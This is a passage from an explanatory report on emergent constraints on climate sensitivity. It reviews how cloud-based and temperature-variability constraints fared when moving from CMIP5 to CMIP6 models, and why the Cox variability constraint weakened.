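| Zhai | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.26 | < 0.0001 | 3.35 ± 0.74 | 3.79 ± 0.67 |
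| Volodin | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.0004 | 0.006 | 3.74 ± 0.64 | 4.21 ± 1.04 |
| Sherwood, sum of S and D | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.0002 | 0.014 | 3.42 ± 0.65 | 3.67 ± 1.06 |
| Brient and Schneider | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.0005 | 0.036 | 3.72 ± 0.59 | 4.32 ± 1.07 |
| Sherwood S | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 3.07 ± 0.73 | 3.48 ± 1.07 |
| Tian humidity | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.009 | 0.13 | 3.88 ± 0.75 | 4.15 ± 1.10 |
| Su | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 3.30 ± 0.88 | 3.77 ± 1.35 |
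| Sherwood D | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.28 | 3.65 ± 0.64 | 3.77 ± 1.06 |
| Cox | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.54 | 3.03 ± 0.73 | 3.71 ± 1.09 |
| Tian rain | 0.33 | < 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.82 | 3.87 ± 0.67 | 3.84 ± 1.09 |
| Lipat | 0.18 | < 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.68 | 2.97 ± 0.75 | 3.75 ± 1.11 |

Eight constraints have a p-value below 0.05 in CMIP5, and five do in CMIP6. Only three meet that threshold in both: Volodin's, Sherwood's sum, and Brient and Schneider's. The other two that meet it in CMIP6, Zhai's and Sherwood's S, did not meet it in CMIP5.

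Five of the 11 constraints passed, far more than the one in 20 or so that should pass by luck if none had any real connection with ECS. Schlund and colleagues conclude that at least a few constraints have some skill, though much less than nearly all the original studies suggested. But their p-values treat related models as independent. An R² of 0.12 has a p-value of about 0.04 across 37 models, but about 0.08 across 26. With a modest allowance for shared code, Brient and Schneider's constraint and Sherwood's S would therefore no longer pass.

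A constraint can also pass with a low p-value and still narrow the range only a little. Volodin's has a p-value of 0.006 in CMIP6, but its R² is 0.18, so it would leave about 91 per cent of the models' spread. Of the 11 constraints, only Zhai's would narrow the CMIP6 range by much.

The previous section's verdicts predicted these results poorly. Three of the four constraints that Caldwell's team supported are in the table. Sherwood's D lost nearly all its correlation, Brient and Schneider's lost most of it, and Zhai's improved. Volodin's, which has no testable explanation, has now passed in two new generations of models. These are too few cases to show that physical explanations don't matter, but the "supported" constraints clearly did not all keep working.

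### Why the ranges widened and moved up

On average, the 66 per cent ranges were 51 per cent wider in CMIP6 than in CMIP5. The weakening of the constraints explains only a minor part of this increase. Leaving out Zhai's constraint, the average R² fell from 0.27 to 0.07, which by the √(1 − r²) rule should widen a range by only about 13 per cent. Most of the rest comes from the models' ECS values, which are more spread out in CMIP6 than in CMIP5. Schlund (2021) also links the wider ranges to this larger spread in his doctoral thesis, *Constraining Uncertainties in Multi-Model Projections of the Future Climate with Observations*.

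The constraints do little to narrow the ECS range in CMIP6. Lipat's observable has almost no correlation with ECS, so its range of ± 1.11 °C is roughly the range one would get without any constraint. Volodin's and Sherwood's ranges are only slightly narrower, at ± 1.04 °C and ± 1.06 °C.

The best estimates also rose, by 12 per cent on average, from about 3.45 to 3.86 °C. This is perhaps more worrying than the wider ranges, because the measurements of the Earth had not changed. With a good constraint, a change in the models' average should not change the estimate. For example, the tight line from the six imaginary models gave 3.66 °C at the measured value of x. If newer models are more sensitive for the reason that the constraint captures, their x is larger too, so they sit further up the same line and the estimate stays at 3.66 °C. If they are more sensitive for some other reason, they sit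 above the line and raise the estimate.

Schlund and colleagues found that the average ECS of the models rose without a matching shift in the observables, so the fitted lines gave a higher ECS at the measured values. A constraint that looked precise in CMIP5 had therefore depended on the average sensitivity of the CMIP5 models, and the quoted error bar did not reflect this dependence.

### Zhai's constraint: 0.38, 0.05, 0.62

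Zhai's observable, the seasonal change in low cloud per degree of sea warming, has the strangest results in the table. Zhai and colleagues found the relationship using CMIP3 and CMIP5 models, so CMIP5 should have been the easy test.

Schlund and colleagues traced the problem to the choice of models. R² was 0.38 with the CMIP5 models from the original study, but fell to 0.05 when they added 11 CMIP5 models that the study had not used. Several of the 11 are closely related, such as ACCESS1-0 and ACCESS1-3, so a few unusual model families may have had a large effect. Su's constraint may have a similar problem. Its R² was 0.34 (a correlation of 0.58) in the 13 CMIP5 models that Caldwell's team used, but 0.08 in the larger set. Differences in the calculation may explain part of that gap.

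An R² from 15 or even 26 related models is a poor estimate of how strong a relationship is. Zhai's constraint was the best predictor of ECS in CMIP6, but anyone who had tested it on all the available CMIP5 models would have rejected it, and the original models alone would have given too much confidence in it. If each generation were equivalent to 17 independent models, two samples from one underlying relationship would differ as much as Zhai's two results about once in 37 tries. With 11 constraints under test, the chance that at least one would differ that much is about one in four.

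The CMIP6 result still supports the constraint, because nobody had used those models to find it. But 0.62 is the highest of 11 results, so it is probably an overestimate. Oddly, Brient and Schneider's constraint fell to 0.12, even though it relies on the same mechanism. One possible reason is that Brient and Schneider use clouds within 30° of the equator, while Zhai uses those between 20° and 40°, which is closer to where the new disagreement among the CMIP6 models arose. This is only a guess, and Schlund and colleagues simply call the result surprising.

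### The clouds that changed in CMIP6

Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020), in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, worked out why the newer models warm more. The average ECS of 27 CMIP6 models was 3.9 °C, up from 3.3 °C in CMIP5, and ten of the 27 were above 4.5 °C. To allow for related models, they averaged the models from each centre before testing for significance, which reduced the CMIP6 sample from 27 to 19. The rise in the average was then not statistically significant (p = 0.16), but the increase in the spread was (p = 0.04).

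They then separated the contributions of forcing and feedbacks to the rise. Swapping the two generations' average forcing changed the average ECS by 0.11 °C, while swapping their average feedback parameter changed it by 0.33 °C. In CMIP5, the models with the most amplifying feedbacks also had the weakest forcing, which held their sensitivity down. In CMIP6, such models had roughly average forcing, so several reached sensitivities that no CMIP5 model had.

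The change in feedback came from clouds, mainly low clouds outside the tropics. The average low-cloud feedback rose from 0.09 to 0.21 watts per square metre per degree, with a large increase between 30° and 50°S.

Many clouds over the Southern Ocean are a mixture of ice crystals and water droplets that stay liquid below freezing. Warming turns some of the ice into liquid, which makes the clouds brighter and longer-lived, so they reflect more sunlight and limit the warming. A model that starts with too much ice has more to turn into liquid, which makes this effect stronger. Many CMIP6 models start with more liquid, so their clouds brighten less and limit the warming less.

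Most of the cloud constraints concern tropical and subtropical low clouds, where the CMIP5 models differed most. If the newer models also differ over the Southern Ocean, a measurement near the equator will be less informative about their total warming.

### Accidents, different clouds or missing processes

Some of the relationships were probably accidents. The R² for Tian's rain index fell from 0.33 to almost zero, and the slope of Su's relationship changed sign. But accidents can't easily explain all 11 results, because the other ten slopes had the expected sign in CMIP6. If the signs had been random, the chance of at least ten of the 11 being as expected would have been about 1 in 170. The true odds are less extreme, because the constraints overlap and the models share code with their predecessors.

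*Do Cloud-Based Emergent Constraints on Climate Sensitivity Fail in CMIP6?* (Lutsko, 2020) provides direct evidence that the models now disagree about different clouds. It measured how clouds respond to local temperature in each 5° by 5° box of the globe. In 18 CMIP5 models, the response predicted ECS best around the edges of the subtropical cloud sheets, especially near Hawaii. In CMIP6 the response in these areas no longer predicted ECS, and the Southern Ocean showed only hints of a relationship. Lutsko suggested that CMIP6 may contain three kinds of model: those with low sensitivity, those with high sensitivity because of subtropical clouds, and those with high sensitivity because of Southern Ocean clouds. An observable from either region would then fail to identify one of the high-sensitivity groups.

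A year later, in *Emergent Constraints on Regional Cloud Feedbacks*, Lutsko, Popp and colleagues (2021) calculated the cloud feedback in five latitude bands. In CMIP5, only the tropical feedback was clearly related to ECS, with an R² of 0.54. In CMIP6, the R² was 0.56 for the tropics and 0.24 for the southern mid-latitudes. Among CMIP6 models with an ECS below 4 °C, the tropical R² fell to 0.14, so a model with little tropical cloud feedback could have an ECS of 2 °C or nearly 4 °C. Excluding high-ECS models tends to weaken any correlation, but the tropical relationship in CMIP5 remained under the same cutoff.

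This explanation is incomplete, because the tropical feedback was as closely related to ECS in CMIP6 as in CMIP5. If an observable is linked to ECS only through tropical clouds, its R² with ECS is roughly its R² with the tropical feedback times that feedback's R² with ECS. For one of the team's own observables, the monthly variation of tropical clouds over 50 years, that gives 0.64 × 0.54 = 0.35 in CMIP5 and 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.25 in CMIP6. A good tropical observable should therefore have lost some of its predictive power but not most of it, so several of the 11 probably never measured the tropical feedback well.

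Schlund and colleagues also suggest that the older models left out important processes. Fewer processes can differ in an ensemble of simpler models, so a single one is more likely to dominate the disagreement about ECS. CMIP6 models treat mixed ice-and-water clouds and airborne particles in more detail, and some simulate Southern Ocean clouds better than earlier models did. If the added processes are important on Earth, the CMIP5 constraints understated the uncertainty in ECS from the start, and no one could have discovered this from the CMIP5 data.

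However, a more detailed model is not always more accurate. Some of the most sensitive CMIP6 models appear to exaggerate recent warming. If their Southern Ocean clouds are wrong, the constraints may have weakened because the newer ensemble contains new errors. Comparing CMIP5 with CMIP6 cannot show whether this happened, because the comparison includes no new measurements of Earth. Tan, McCoy and Elsaesser have tried to judge how realistic the new behaviour is by relating the Southern Ocean feedback to the amount of liquid water in the clouds and to how strongly the clouds' brightness depends on that amount.

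### Constraining the feedback itself

Schlund and colleagues advise treating a process-based constraint as a constraint on the process rather than on ECS. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that differences in tropical clouds contribute a standard deviation of 0.7 °C to the models' ECS and everything else independently contributes 0.4 °C. An observable that correlates at 0.8 with the tropical part will correlate at 0.69 with ECS. If the tropical part stays the same in the next generation but everything else contributes 0.9 °C, the correlation with ECS falls to 0.49, even though the observable predicts tropical clouds as well as before.

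Lutsko and colleagues' results support this advice. Their two measures of how tropical clouds vary, one monthly and one annual, were significantly related to the tropical cloud feedback in both generations and in every period they tried. Combining these measures with satellite data, they concluded that the tropical cloud feedback probably amplifies warming. In the other four bands, no relationship held reliably in both generations. Thackeray and colleagues found that the snow constraint, which also targets a single feedback, held in CMIP6 too.

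Judging processes by their correlation with ECS can also lead researchers to discard ones that matter. Caldwell and colleagues tested two further constraints on high-latitude clouds but left them out of the study because both correlated poorly with ECS. They concluded that only tropical clouds had a strong effect on ECS. A few years later, clouds outside the tropics turned out to be the main reason for the higher sensitivities in CMIP6.

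The disadvantage is that a constraint on one feedback isn't enough to estimate ECS, which is what most people want to know. Researchers also need constraints on all the other important feedbacks and on the forcing, and a way to combine them that accounts for their overlaps.

### Why a new generation is only a partial test

The 42 CMIP6 models that Schlund and colleagues studied are not a fresh sample. They include many successors of CMIP5 models, four versions of the American model CESM2, and MCM-UA-1-0, whose reference paper dates from 2002.

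When a constraint holds in a new generation of models, the result is weaker evidence if those models inherited code from the previous generation. Suppose an accidental correlation of 0.7 appears in one generation, and half of the next generation consists of unchanged models. Even if the observable has no relationship with ECS in the other half, the overall correlation will be about 0.35. Across 40 models, that has a p-value of about 0.03, so the accidental correlation would still be significant at the 5% level. Inherited code is a less likely explanation when a constraint fails, because shared code should have helped it hold.

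But a failure doesn't prove that the relationship was an accident. Caldwell and colleagues describe two ways a real constraint could appear in one generation of models and not in another. Modellers might add a process that creates or hides the relationship, or they might learn about a constraint and adjust their models to match the measurement, so that the observable no longer varies enough across models to predict anything. The team found it hard to imagine that either had affected their 19 constraints between CMIP3 and CMIP5. Between CMIP5 and CMIP6, the changes to Southern Ocean clouds look a lot like the first kind of change.

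*Emergent constraints on the large scale atmospheric circulation and regional hydroclimate* uses CMIP6 as a "partial out-of-sample test" of three constraints. The first, on the position of the southern jet stream, still holds and is useful. The second, which links a pattern of atmospheric waves to future winds over North America, also holds, but the newer models simulate the present-day waves better, so measuring them no longer rules out many projections. The third, on rainfall in California, was not reliable. A test that measured only how much each constraint narrowed the range would not have distinguished the third from the second, where the models had improved.

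CMIP7 should provide the next test once its results are out. Recent work has updated the observations instead of the models, and it concerns TCR more than the cloud constraints on ECS. It includes *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (2026) and *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026).

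The CMIP7 test may be harder to interpret than the last one. If many modeling groups keep their models' ECS below 4 °C, as at least one has, the models will differ less in ECS, which will tend to weaken correlations with it even for a constraint that reflects a real physical relationship. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by also testing whether each observable still predicts the feedback it is supposed to measure.

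## Why did a constraint derived from theory weaken?

The constraint based on temperature variability lost nearly all its predictive power in CMIP6. Several others did about as badly, but this one had a stronger theoretical basis. Cox, Huntingford and Williamson (2018), in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability*, used a simple equation for global temperature to predict what should correlate with ECS, then looked for that relationship in the models. Caldwell and colleagues would accept an ordinary significance test when the prediction comes first like this. The derivation also meant that researchers could later check each of its assumptions and look for the one that had failed.

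### Fluctuations as a guide to sensitivity

Global temperature varies from year to year even when nothing outside the climate system pushes it, because shifting winds and clouds change how much heat gets in. After a warm year, the planet tends to drift back to normal because a warmer surface sheds more energy, and λ measures how strong this effect is. The smaller λ is, the further temperature wanders, the longer it takes to return, and the more warming a given amount of CO2 causes. Similarly, a weight on a soft spring bounces widely when jostled and sinks a long way when the load increases.

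The general version of this idea is the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which relates an undisturbed system's random fluctuations to its response to a push. The theorem goes back to Einstein's 1905 work on Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid, and Leith applied it to climate in 1975. In 2007 Schwartz tried to use it to estimate climate sensitivity directly from the temperature record. Other researchers showed that his method could not reliably recover the known sensitivities of climate models. Annan, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020), in *What could we learn about climate sensitivity from variability*, suggest that this is why most people ignored the approach for the next decade. Cox's team revived it as an emergent constraint, so they needed the theory only to choose the observable and used climate models to convert it into degrees of ECS.

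### From random weather to ECS

Their starting point was the Hasselmann model, which treats the atmosphere, the land and the upper ocean as a single well-mixed box with heat capacity C:

C dT/dt = Q − λT

T is the departure of global temperature from its long-term level. Q is the forcing from random weather, which is uncorrelated from one moment to the next and has a typical size of σQ. The equation is the energy balance from the start of the report, with the imbalance heating the box.

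Suppose the box is warm and the random forcing stops. T then decays, and after one year the fraction left is e^(−λ/C), with C in watt-years per square metre per degree. New weather has nothing to do with last year's temperature, so this fraction is also the correlation between one year's temperature and the next year's, α. That gives

−ln α = λ/C

The size of the fluctuations depends on a balance. Random forcing adds variance to the temperature at a rate of σQ²/C² a year, while the pull back to normal removes it at a rate of 2(λ/C)σT², where σT is the standard deviation of temperature. The two rates are equal when

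σT² = σQ²/(2λC)

Neither equation gives λ by itself, because both contain the heat capacity. Dividing the second by the first removes it:

σT²/(−ln α) = σQ²/(2λ²)

Cox and colleagues call the square root of this quantity Ψ (the Greek letter psi):

Ψ = σT/√(−ln α) = σQ/(√2 λ)

Since ECS = F/λ, it follows that

ECS = √2 (F/σQ) Ψ

Calculating Ψ requires only a list of annual temperatures. If the temperatures typically differ from the trend by 0.1 °C and α is 0.5, Ψ is 0.1/√0.693 = 0.12 °C.

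The ratio F/σQ is harder to estimate. Nobody can observe the forcing from doubled CO2 directly, and satellite records of Earth's energy balance were too short to give a reliable σQ. Cox's team avoided this problem by assuming that the ratio was unrelated to ECS across the models. If so, the models should fall near a line on a plot of ECS against Ψ, and the slope of the fitted line can replace the unknown ratio. They tested the assumption by using the variability of the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere as a proxy for σQ, and found only a weak correlation between the ratio and ECS. The same group's follow-up paper, *Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and Nijsse, 2018), reports a correlation of −0.02.

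### 2.8 °C from 16 models

Cox and colleagues used 16 CMIP5 models, one from each modelling centre. Where a centre had several, they chose the one that best matched the observed warming since 1880. They then moved a 55-year window along each model's temperature record, subtracted the linear trend within each window, calculated Ψ from the remaining variation, and averaged the results. They used this variation rather than the warming trend because models with high and low sensitivity had reproduced the trend about equally well.

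The correlation between Ψ and ECS was 0.77, which has a p-value of about 0.0005 for a single prediction made in advance and tested across 16 independent models. The observed Ψ was about 0.13 °C, which implied an ECS of 2.8 °C, with a 66 per cent range of 2.2–3.4 °C and a 95 per cent range of 1.6–4.0 °C. The IPCC's likely range was still 1.5–4.5 °C at the time. The team put the chance of an ECS above 4 °C at less than 1 in 40, whereas Sherwood's mixing constraint gave a best estimate of about 4 °C.

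The fitted slope was 12.1, close to the 12.2 that the equation predicts with the models' average value for F/σQ, which looked like strong support for the theory. But the equation also predicts that the line passes through zero, and the fitted line doesn't. Rypdal, Fredriksen and colleagues objected in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity is an artefact of historical forcing* that this intercept has no theoretical justification. Multiplying the observed Ψ by the theoretical slope gives an ECS of only 1.6 °C, so the other 1.2 °C of the published estimate comes from the intercept. The theory determined the choice of observable, but the ECS estimate depends heavily on the particular 16 models used.

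### How natural were the fluctuations?

The derivation describes a climate disturbed only by random weather. Between 1880 and 2016, the real climate and the models simulating it also responded to volcanic eruptions, pollution and greenhouse gases. Subtracting a straight line from 55 years of data does not remove the dip after an eruption, or fully remove a warming trend that speeds up halfway through.

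Three groups published objections in *Nature* in November 2018, and all three involved this problem. *Assumptions for emergent constraints* (Brown, Stolpe and Caldeira, 2018) and *Climate constraint reflects forced signal* (Po-Chedley, Proistosescu and colleagues, 2018) both showed that detrending did not remove all of the forced changes. Po-Chedley's team used ten runs of one model, CSIRO-Mk3-6-0, that differed only in their random weather. Averaging the ten runs cancels most of the weather and leaves the forced change, which can then be subtracted from each run. Compared with this method, straight-line detrending overestimated Ψ after about 1950, when human influence was growing quickly.

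They also calculated Ψ in control runs, where CO2 and other external influences stay fixed. Over the full length of these runs the correlation with ECS was 0.80, so the relationship exists for natural variability alone. But Earth's temperature record is only 137 years long. When they cut random 137-year pieces from the control runs, only about 7 per cent of the samples reached a correlation of 0.77. The forcing that the detrending was meant to remove had probably strengthened the historical relationship.

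The implied ECS depended on which data went in:

| Data used for Ψ | Central ECS (°C) | 95 per cent range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1880–2016, as originally published | 2.8 | 1.6–4.0 |
| 1880–1975 only | 3.2 | about 1.8–4.6 |
| 1880–1962 only | 3.3 | 1.9–4.7 |
| Control runs for the models, 1880–2016 for Earth | 4.0 | 2.6–5.4 |

The last row is not a fair estimate of ECS and is probably too high, because it compares an observed Ψ that includes forced changes with models that have none. It does show that the low upper limit in the original result came from the response to historical forcing. The row for 1880–1975 is from Rypdal and colleagues, who point out that the models' own sensitivities average 3.3 °C with a standard deviation of 0.7 °C. The constrained estimate for that period was 3.2 ± 0.7 °C, so without the last forty years of data the measurement added practically no information beyond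 the models' own range.

They also varied the window, and the central estimate was 3.4 °C with 5-year windows, 2.5 °C with 25-year windows and 2.9 °C with 75-year windows. Cox's team had tried widths from 45 to 70 years and chosen 55, where the uncertainty was smallest and the slope closest to the theoretical one. James Annan, who followed the debate on his blog, called this a case of "researcher degrees of freedom" in *Comments on Cox et al* (2018). He didn't think the team had done anything badly wrong, but he suspected that a series of reasonable choices had led to a somewhat lucky result, which would make the p-value and the confidence limits formally invalid. The theory had fixed the observable in advance, but not the window, the period or the models. Adding six more CMIP5 models, for example, lowered R² from 0.59 to 0.42 in Po-Chedley's analysis.

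Annan's check of the detrending was more favourable to Cox's team. In 100 runs of the German MPI model, α was about 0.5 whether he used control runs, subtracted a straight line or subtracted the average of all the runs. His result doesn't contradict the one from CSIRO-Mk3-6-0, because it covers a different model and only α, which is one of the two quantities used to calculate Ψ.

*Cox et al. reply* (2018) accepted that forced changes remained in the data, but argued that they helped by spreading the models out along the line, because more sensitive models should respond more strongly to the same volcanic eruptions. The follow-up paper by Williamson and colleagues gives this some support. The correlation was 0.68 in control runs and 0.77 in historical runs, and the two slopes became very similar after the team allowed for the larger forcing in the historical runs.

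The argument is physically sensible, but it changes the constraint. The derivation was about random fluctuations, while the reply relies partly on a response to known events. Annan thought this basically contradicted the original hypothesis. The reply also requires the forcing to be the same in every model, which is only roughly true, because models differ in historical forcing, particularly in the effect of pollution particles.

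### What the deep ocean does to Ψ

Rypdal and colleagues had another complaint, which was that a single box leaves out the deep ocean. Williamson and colleagues answered it by adding a second box with temperature T₀. The surface equation becomes

C dT/dt = Q − λT − γ(T − T₀)

where γ measures how readily heat passes between the surface and the deep ocean. In fits to CMIP5 models, the surface adjusts in about 4 years and the deep ocean in about 250. Over a few years T₀ hardly changes, so a warm surface loses heat both to space and to the water below. The pull back to normal is then λ + γ instead of λ, and the same algebra as before gives approximately

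Ψ ≈ σQ/(√2 (λ + γ))

This closely resembles the formula for the transient response, TCR ≈ F/(λ + κ), and Annan and colleagues found that Ψ follows TCR more closely than it follows ECS. Ψ is therefore no longer strictly proportional to ECS, but Williamson's team argued that the relationship is still nearly linear for the parameter values of CMIP5 models. They found the same for a third model, in which heat diffuses down through the ocean.

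Annan's team agreed about the middle of the range but found that the relationship flattens above about 4 °C. A rough calculation shows why. In their standard setup, the deep ocean takes up about 0.91 watts per square metre for each degree of surface warming. With F at 3.9, raising ECS from 2 °C to 4 °C lowers λ from 1.95 to 0.98, and the sum of λ and ocean uptake from 2.86 to 1.89. Ψ therefore rises by about 52 per cent, whereas it would double in the one-box model. Raising ECS from 4 °C to 8 °C increases Ψ by only another 35 per cent, because ocean uptake then makes up most of the sum and further decreases in λ have little effect.

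Random variation makes this worse. The team ran 1,000 simulations of 150 years at each level of sensitivity, and the spread in Ψ grew as sensitivity rose. In their two-layer model, the average Ψ is 0.10 when ECS is 2.5 °C. But if someone measured a Ψ of 0.10 in a single 150-year record, they could only say with 90 per cent confidence that ECS was between 1.8 and 8.1 °C, even if they knew everything about the model except its sensitivity.

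To test whether a better statistic than Ψ would help, they used the entire sequence of annual temperatures, which contains at least as much information as any summary of it. For a true ECS of 2.5 °C, the 90 per cent range was still about 1.9 to 6.8 °C. Including the historical forcing, with some uncertainty about pollution, narrowed the range to about 1.8 to 6.0 °C, which supports the claim in Cox's reply that forced changes carry useful information. All these figures are best cases, since they assume a perfect model and perfect measurements.

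The ranges are also lopsided, because temperature variability is fairly good evidence against a very low sensitivity but poor evidence against a high one. Cox and colleagues used a straight-line fit, which assumes the same scatter everywhere and so gives a symmetric range. With the observed Ψ of 0.13 and realistic uncertainty about the other parameters, Annan's team got a 95 per cent range of 0.9 to 5.1 °C, compared with the original 1.6 to 4.0 °C. The upper limit, which was the most newsworthy part of the 2018 result, therefore had the weakest support.

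Even a two-box model leaves out a lot. The climate scientist Michael Mann doubted that random pushes and a steady pull could describe El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that affects global temperature for a year or so at a time. The box models also get the mix of fast and slow fluctuations wrong. Of the three simple models Williamson's team tried, only the diffusion model had a mix like that in observations and full climate models.

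### The assumption that failed in CMIP6

Annan wrote in 2018 that the real test would come with CMIP6, although he expected similarities between CMIP5 and CMIP6 models to make it easier than it should be. All three original authors co-wrote *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and colleagues, 2024), which examined why the constraint had weakened. The correlation between Ψ and ECS fell from 0.66 across 15 CMIP5 models to 0.31 across 33 CMIP6 models.

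The choice of model runs happened to make the CMIP6 correlation slightly high. Many models have several historical runs that differ only in their weather, and when the team picked runs at random 1,000 times, the correlation averaged 0.18. In CMIP5, the correlation could range from 0.14 to 0.82 depending on the runs chosen, although values near either extreme were rare.

The team then tested the assumptions behind the formula. The simple equations still described the newer models well over a few years. Detrending had left some forced changes in both generations, so that could not easily explain the difference. F was unrelated to ECS in both generations. The remaining candidate was σQ, whose correlation with ECS was −0.09 in CMIP5 but −0.58 in CMIP6. In the newer generation, models with high sensitivity tended to have weaker random forcing.

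Three imaginary models show the effect, with F at 3.9 in each:

| | λ | σQ | Ψ (°C) | ECS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.141 | 3.0 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.230 | 4.9 |
| Model C | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.141 | 4.9 |

A and B have equally strong random forcing, and their Ψ values are easy to distinguish. C is as sensitive as B, but its random forcing is weaker. This exactly offsets its weaker tendency to return to equilibrium, so C has the same Ψ as A although it warms by almost 2 °C more. An ensemble of models like A and B would therefore produce a good constraint, while one of models like A and C would produce none.

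As a check, Williamson and colleagues built a one-box and a two-box imitation of each climate model. When every imitation had the same σQ, the correlation between Ψ and ECS was similar in the CMIP5 and CMIP6 sets, and well above the correlation in the real CMIP6 models. When each imitation had its own σQ, the CMIP6 correlation dropped to roughly the real value. The two-box imitations also include the flattening that Annan's team described, so the flattening is unlikely to be the main reason the constraint weakened.

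Dividing Ψ by σQ brought the relationship back in both generations, with p-values below 0.001. The team concluded that the theory is sound and that only the assumption about σQ had failed. The restored relationship is weaker evidence for this than it looks. They did not measure σQ independently, but worked it out by rearranging the formula for variance:

σQ = σT √(2λC)

They took λ and C from each model's run with quadrupled CO2, which is also the source of its ECS. Putting this into Ψ/σQ cancels σT and leaves

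Ψ/σQ = 1/√(2λC × (−ln α))

The new predictor contains λ, and ECS is F/λ, so the two would tend to correlate even if temperature variability were unrelated to sensitivity. The same formula complicates the diagnosis, because if σT were unrelated to ECS, the calculated σQ would automatically be smaller in sensitive models, which have a smaller λ. To say that σQ is correlated with ECS in CMIP6 is therefore partly to say that the sensitive models lack the larger temperature swings the theory predicts.

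Other results also suggest that the theory is only roughly right. When the team combined both generations, the factor linking ECS to (F/σQ)Ψ was about twice the √2 that the one-box model predicts, and about 1.3 times the two-box model's prediction. The near-perfect match between 12.1 and 12.2 in the original study relied on the stand-in for σQ and seems to have been partly luck.

An independent estimate of σQ would resolve much of this and make a constraint from CMIP6 possible. Satellites measure the energy imbalance, N, but calculating Q from it (Q = N + λT) requires λ, the unknown that researchers are trying to find. Williamson's team hopes that someone will find a measurable substitute, and for now offers no estimate of ECS from CMIP6.

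They also don't know why σQ should be related to ECS in one generation of models and not the other. They suggest that σQ, which they fit to annual temperatures, also includes the effect of cloud responses that take less than a year. Cloud feedbacks vary more among CMIP6 models than among their predecessors, so some of that variation may be included in σQ.

### A fact about sixteen models

The derivation combines a physical assumption with one about a particular collection of models. The physical assumption is that a warmer planet sheds more energy, which damps its fluctuations. This should hold on Earth and in any reasonable model. The other assumption is that random forcing is equally strong in models with high and low sensitivity. No physical law requires this, so it can fail in a new collection of models even if nobody has made a mistake.

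Cox's team did check this assumption, which isn't possible for most proposed constraints, but only in the same 16 models in which they found the constraint. Sixteen models are too few to show that two quantities are unrelated. Even if the models were independent, a measured correlation of −0.02 would be compatible with a true one from about −0.5 to 0.5. The change between generations may also not be real. If the true correlation between σQ and ECS were the same in both, the correlations measured in samples of 15 and 33 independent models would still differ by as much as −0.09 and −0.58 do about one time in eleven. So the assumption may have been false in CMIP5 too and gone undetected because there were too few models.

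Applying the constraint to the real world also requires Earth's own σQ to be typical of the models. Suppose every model in an ensemble had a σQ of 0.26, so that Ψ predicted ECS perfectly. If Earth were like Model C, with a σQ of 0.16, the constraint would give 3.0 °C with a tiny error bar when the true ECS was 4.9 °C.

The cloud constraints depend on similar assumptions, and the Southern Ocean clouds in CMIP6 violated them. Many of the other constraints have no simple model behind them, so Williamson and colleagues cannot say whether those constraints weakened for similar reasons. The variability constraint weakened despite its theory, but the theory narrowed the possible causes to a few quantities that could be calculated.

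They advise preferring constraints with as few free quantities as possible between the observable and the response. The snow constraint is the best example, because it has no hidden multiplier like F/σQ that varies between models. For the same reason, they expect constraints that predict future warming from past warming to last longer.

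## Does the warming already observed constrain sensitivity?

Past warming is the most direct observable proposed so far. A model that warms a lot when CO2 doubles should also show a lot of warming to date, and researchers can measure surface temperature far better than clouds. The signal is also large. Carbon Brief's *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming* (2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37 °C in 2025. As with the snow constraint, x and y are the same quantity over two periods, so few hidden factors should affect the relationship between them.

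Constraints based on past warming held up better in CMIP6 than most cloud constraints. Their weakness is an error that both generations of models share.

### Why the record starts around 1970

Warming since the 19th century is a poor guide to sensitivity. Burning fossil fuels releases aerosols, tiny particles that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and the strength of that cooling is quite uncertain. A sensitive model with strong aerosol cooling can warm as much over the whole period as an insensitive model with weak cooling. Around 1970, clean-air rules began to slow the growth of aerosol cooling, while greenhouse gas concentrations kept rising.

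The benefit of a late start follows from the approximations in the first section. Over a few decades, warming ΔT is about ΔF/(λ + κ), where ΔF is the growth in forcing. TCR is about F/(λ + κ). Dividing one by the other removes both λ and κ:

TCR ≈ (F/ΔF) × ΔT

An error in ΔF therefore causes an error in TCR. Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta Otero (2020), in *Historical Warming and Climate Sensitivity*, a doctoral thesis that includes a 2019 paper with Thorsten Mauritsen, compares the increase in forcing over the two periods. Forcing grew by 2.16 ± 0.59 watts per square metre from the late 19th century to 2005–2015, and by 1.29 ± 0.18 from 1970–1989 to 2005–2015. For a given amount of warming, the low end of the first range gives a TCR 75 per cent higher than the high end does. For the second range, the difference is 32 per cent.

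### The estimates from recent trends

The 2019 paper used the warming between 1970–1989 and 1994–2005, leaving a gap to reduce the influence of the Pinatubo eruption. Across 32 versions of CMIP5 models, the values in the thesis give this warming a correlation of about 0.71 with TCR and about 0.50 with ECS.

Tokarska, Stolpe and colleagues (2020) used warming trends from 1981 to 2014 and from 1981 to 2017 in both CMIP5 and CMIP6 in *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models*. CONSTRAIN, the research project behind the study, reported in *Is the strong warming in some CMIP6 climate models likely?* that most of the high-ECS models had warmed faster than Earth. In a conference summary, Stolpe, Tokarska and colleagues (2020) reported that the constraint made the median CMIP6 warming projected by 2050 more than 16 per cent lower in a high-emissions scenario. Nijsse and colleagues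 (2020) based a similar constraint on trends that start at about the same time.

Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024), in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming*, repeated the calculation for 1981–2014 before criticising it, and got much the same answer as the earlier studies. Ribes, Qasmi and Gillett (2021), in *Making climate projections conditional on historical observations*, instead used the CMIP6 models as a starting range for the real climate's response and updated that range with the whole temperature record since 1850. The longer record also helps to separate greenhouse warming from aerosol cooling.

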